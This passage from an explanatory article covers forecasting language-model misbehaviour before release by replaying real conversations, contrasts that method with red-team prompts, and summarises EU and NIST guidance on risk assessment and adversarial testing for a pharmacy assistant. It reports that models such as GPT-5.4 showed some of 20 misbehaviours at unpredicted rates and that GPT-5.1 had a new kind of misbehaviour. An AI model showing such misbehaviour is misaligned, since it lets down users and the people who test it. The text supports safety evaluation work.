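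OpenAI has since tried replaying real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. In the largest error for GPT-5.4, one behaviour was 21 times as common as predicted. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, although they were more accurate for behaviours whose rates had changed substantially.

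Difficult test prompts, such as those from red teams, are useful for finding failures, but the study also shows that they are a poor guide to whether customers will meet those failures more or less often. For behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying ordinary conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI also had prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, but these covered only forbidden content, such as sexual material. For those behaviours, replaying ordinary conversations was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, barely better than chance.

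Replaying past conversations can also reveal failures that nobody had named. Williams and colleagues report that checking the replayed conversations would have exposed a new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.1 before its release. But the method needs past conversations, and a pharmacy releasing its first assistant has none. It might start with customers' chats with its human staff.

### What official guidance asks for

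Official guidance treats listing and testing as parts of one process, but the most detailed rules apply to companies that develop powerful models, not to businesses such as the pharmacy that use them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later.

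The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as risks from the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a developer must follow the chapter's process before major decisions, such as releasing or significantly updating a model. The developer identifies possible systemic risks, analyses how likely and severe they are, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

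A list covers only the first of these steps. The *Safety and Security Chapter* makes model evaluations an integral part of risk assessment throughout a model's life, and the AI Act requires developers of these models to conduct and document adversarial testing.

NIST's 2025 draft guideline on misuse, which is also for developers of powerful models, covers both listing and testing. It uses threat profiles to list risks, and it advises developers to compare their red team with a realistic attacker. The pharmacy could follow the same advice on a smaller scale. A developer's tests of the underlying model won't show whether the pharmacy's own refill tool checks who is asking, so the pharmacy has to test that itself.
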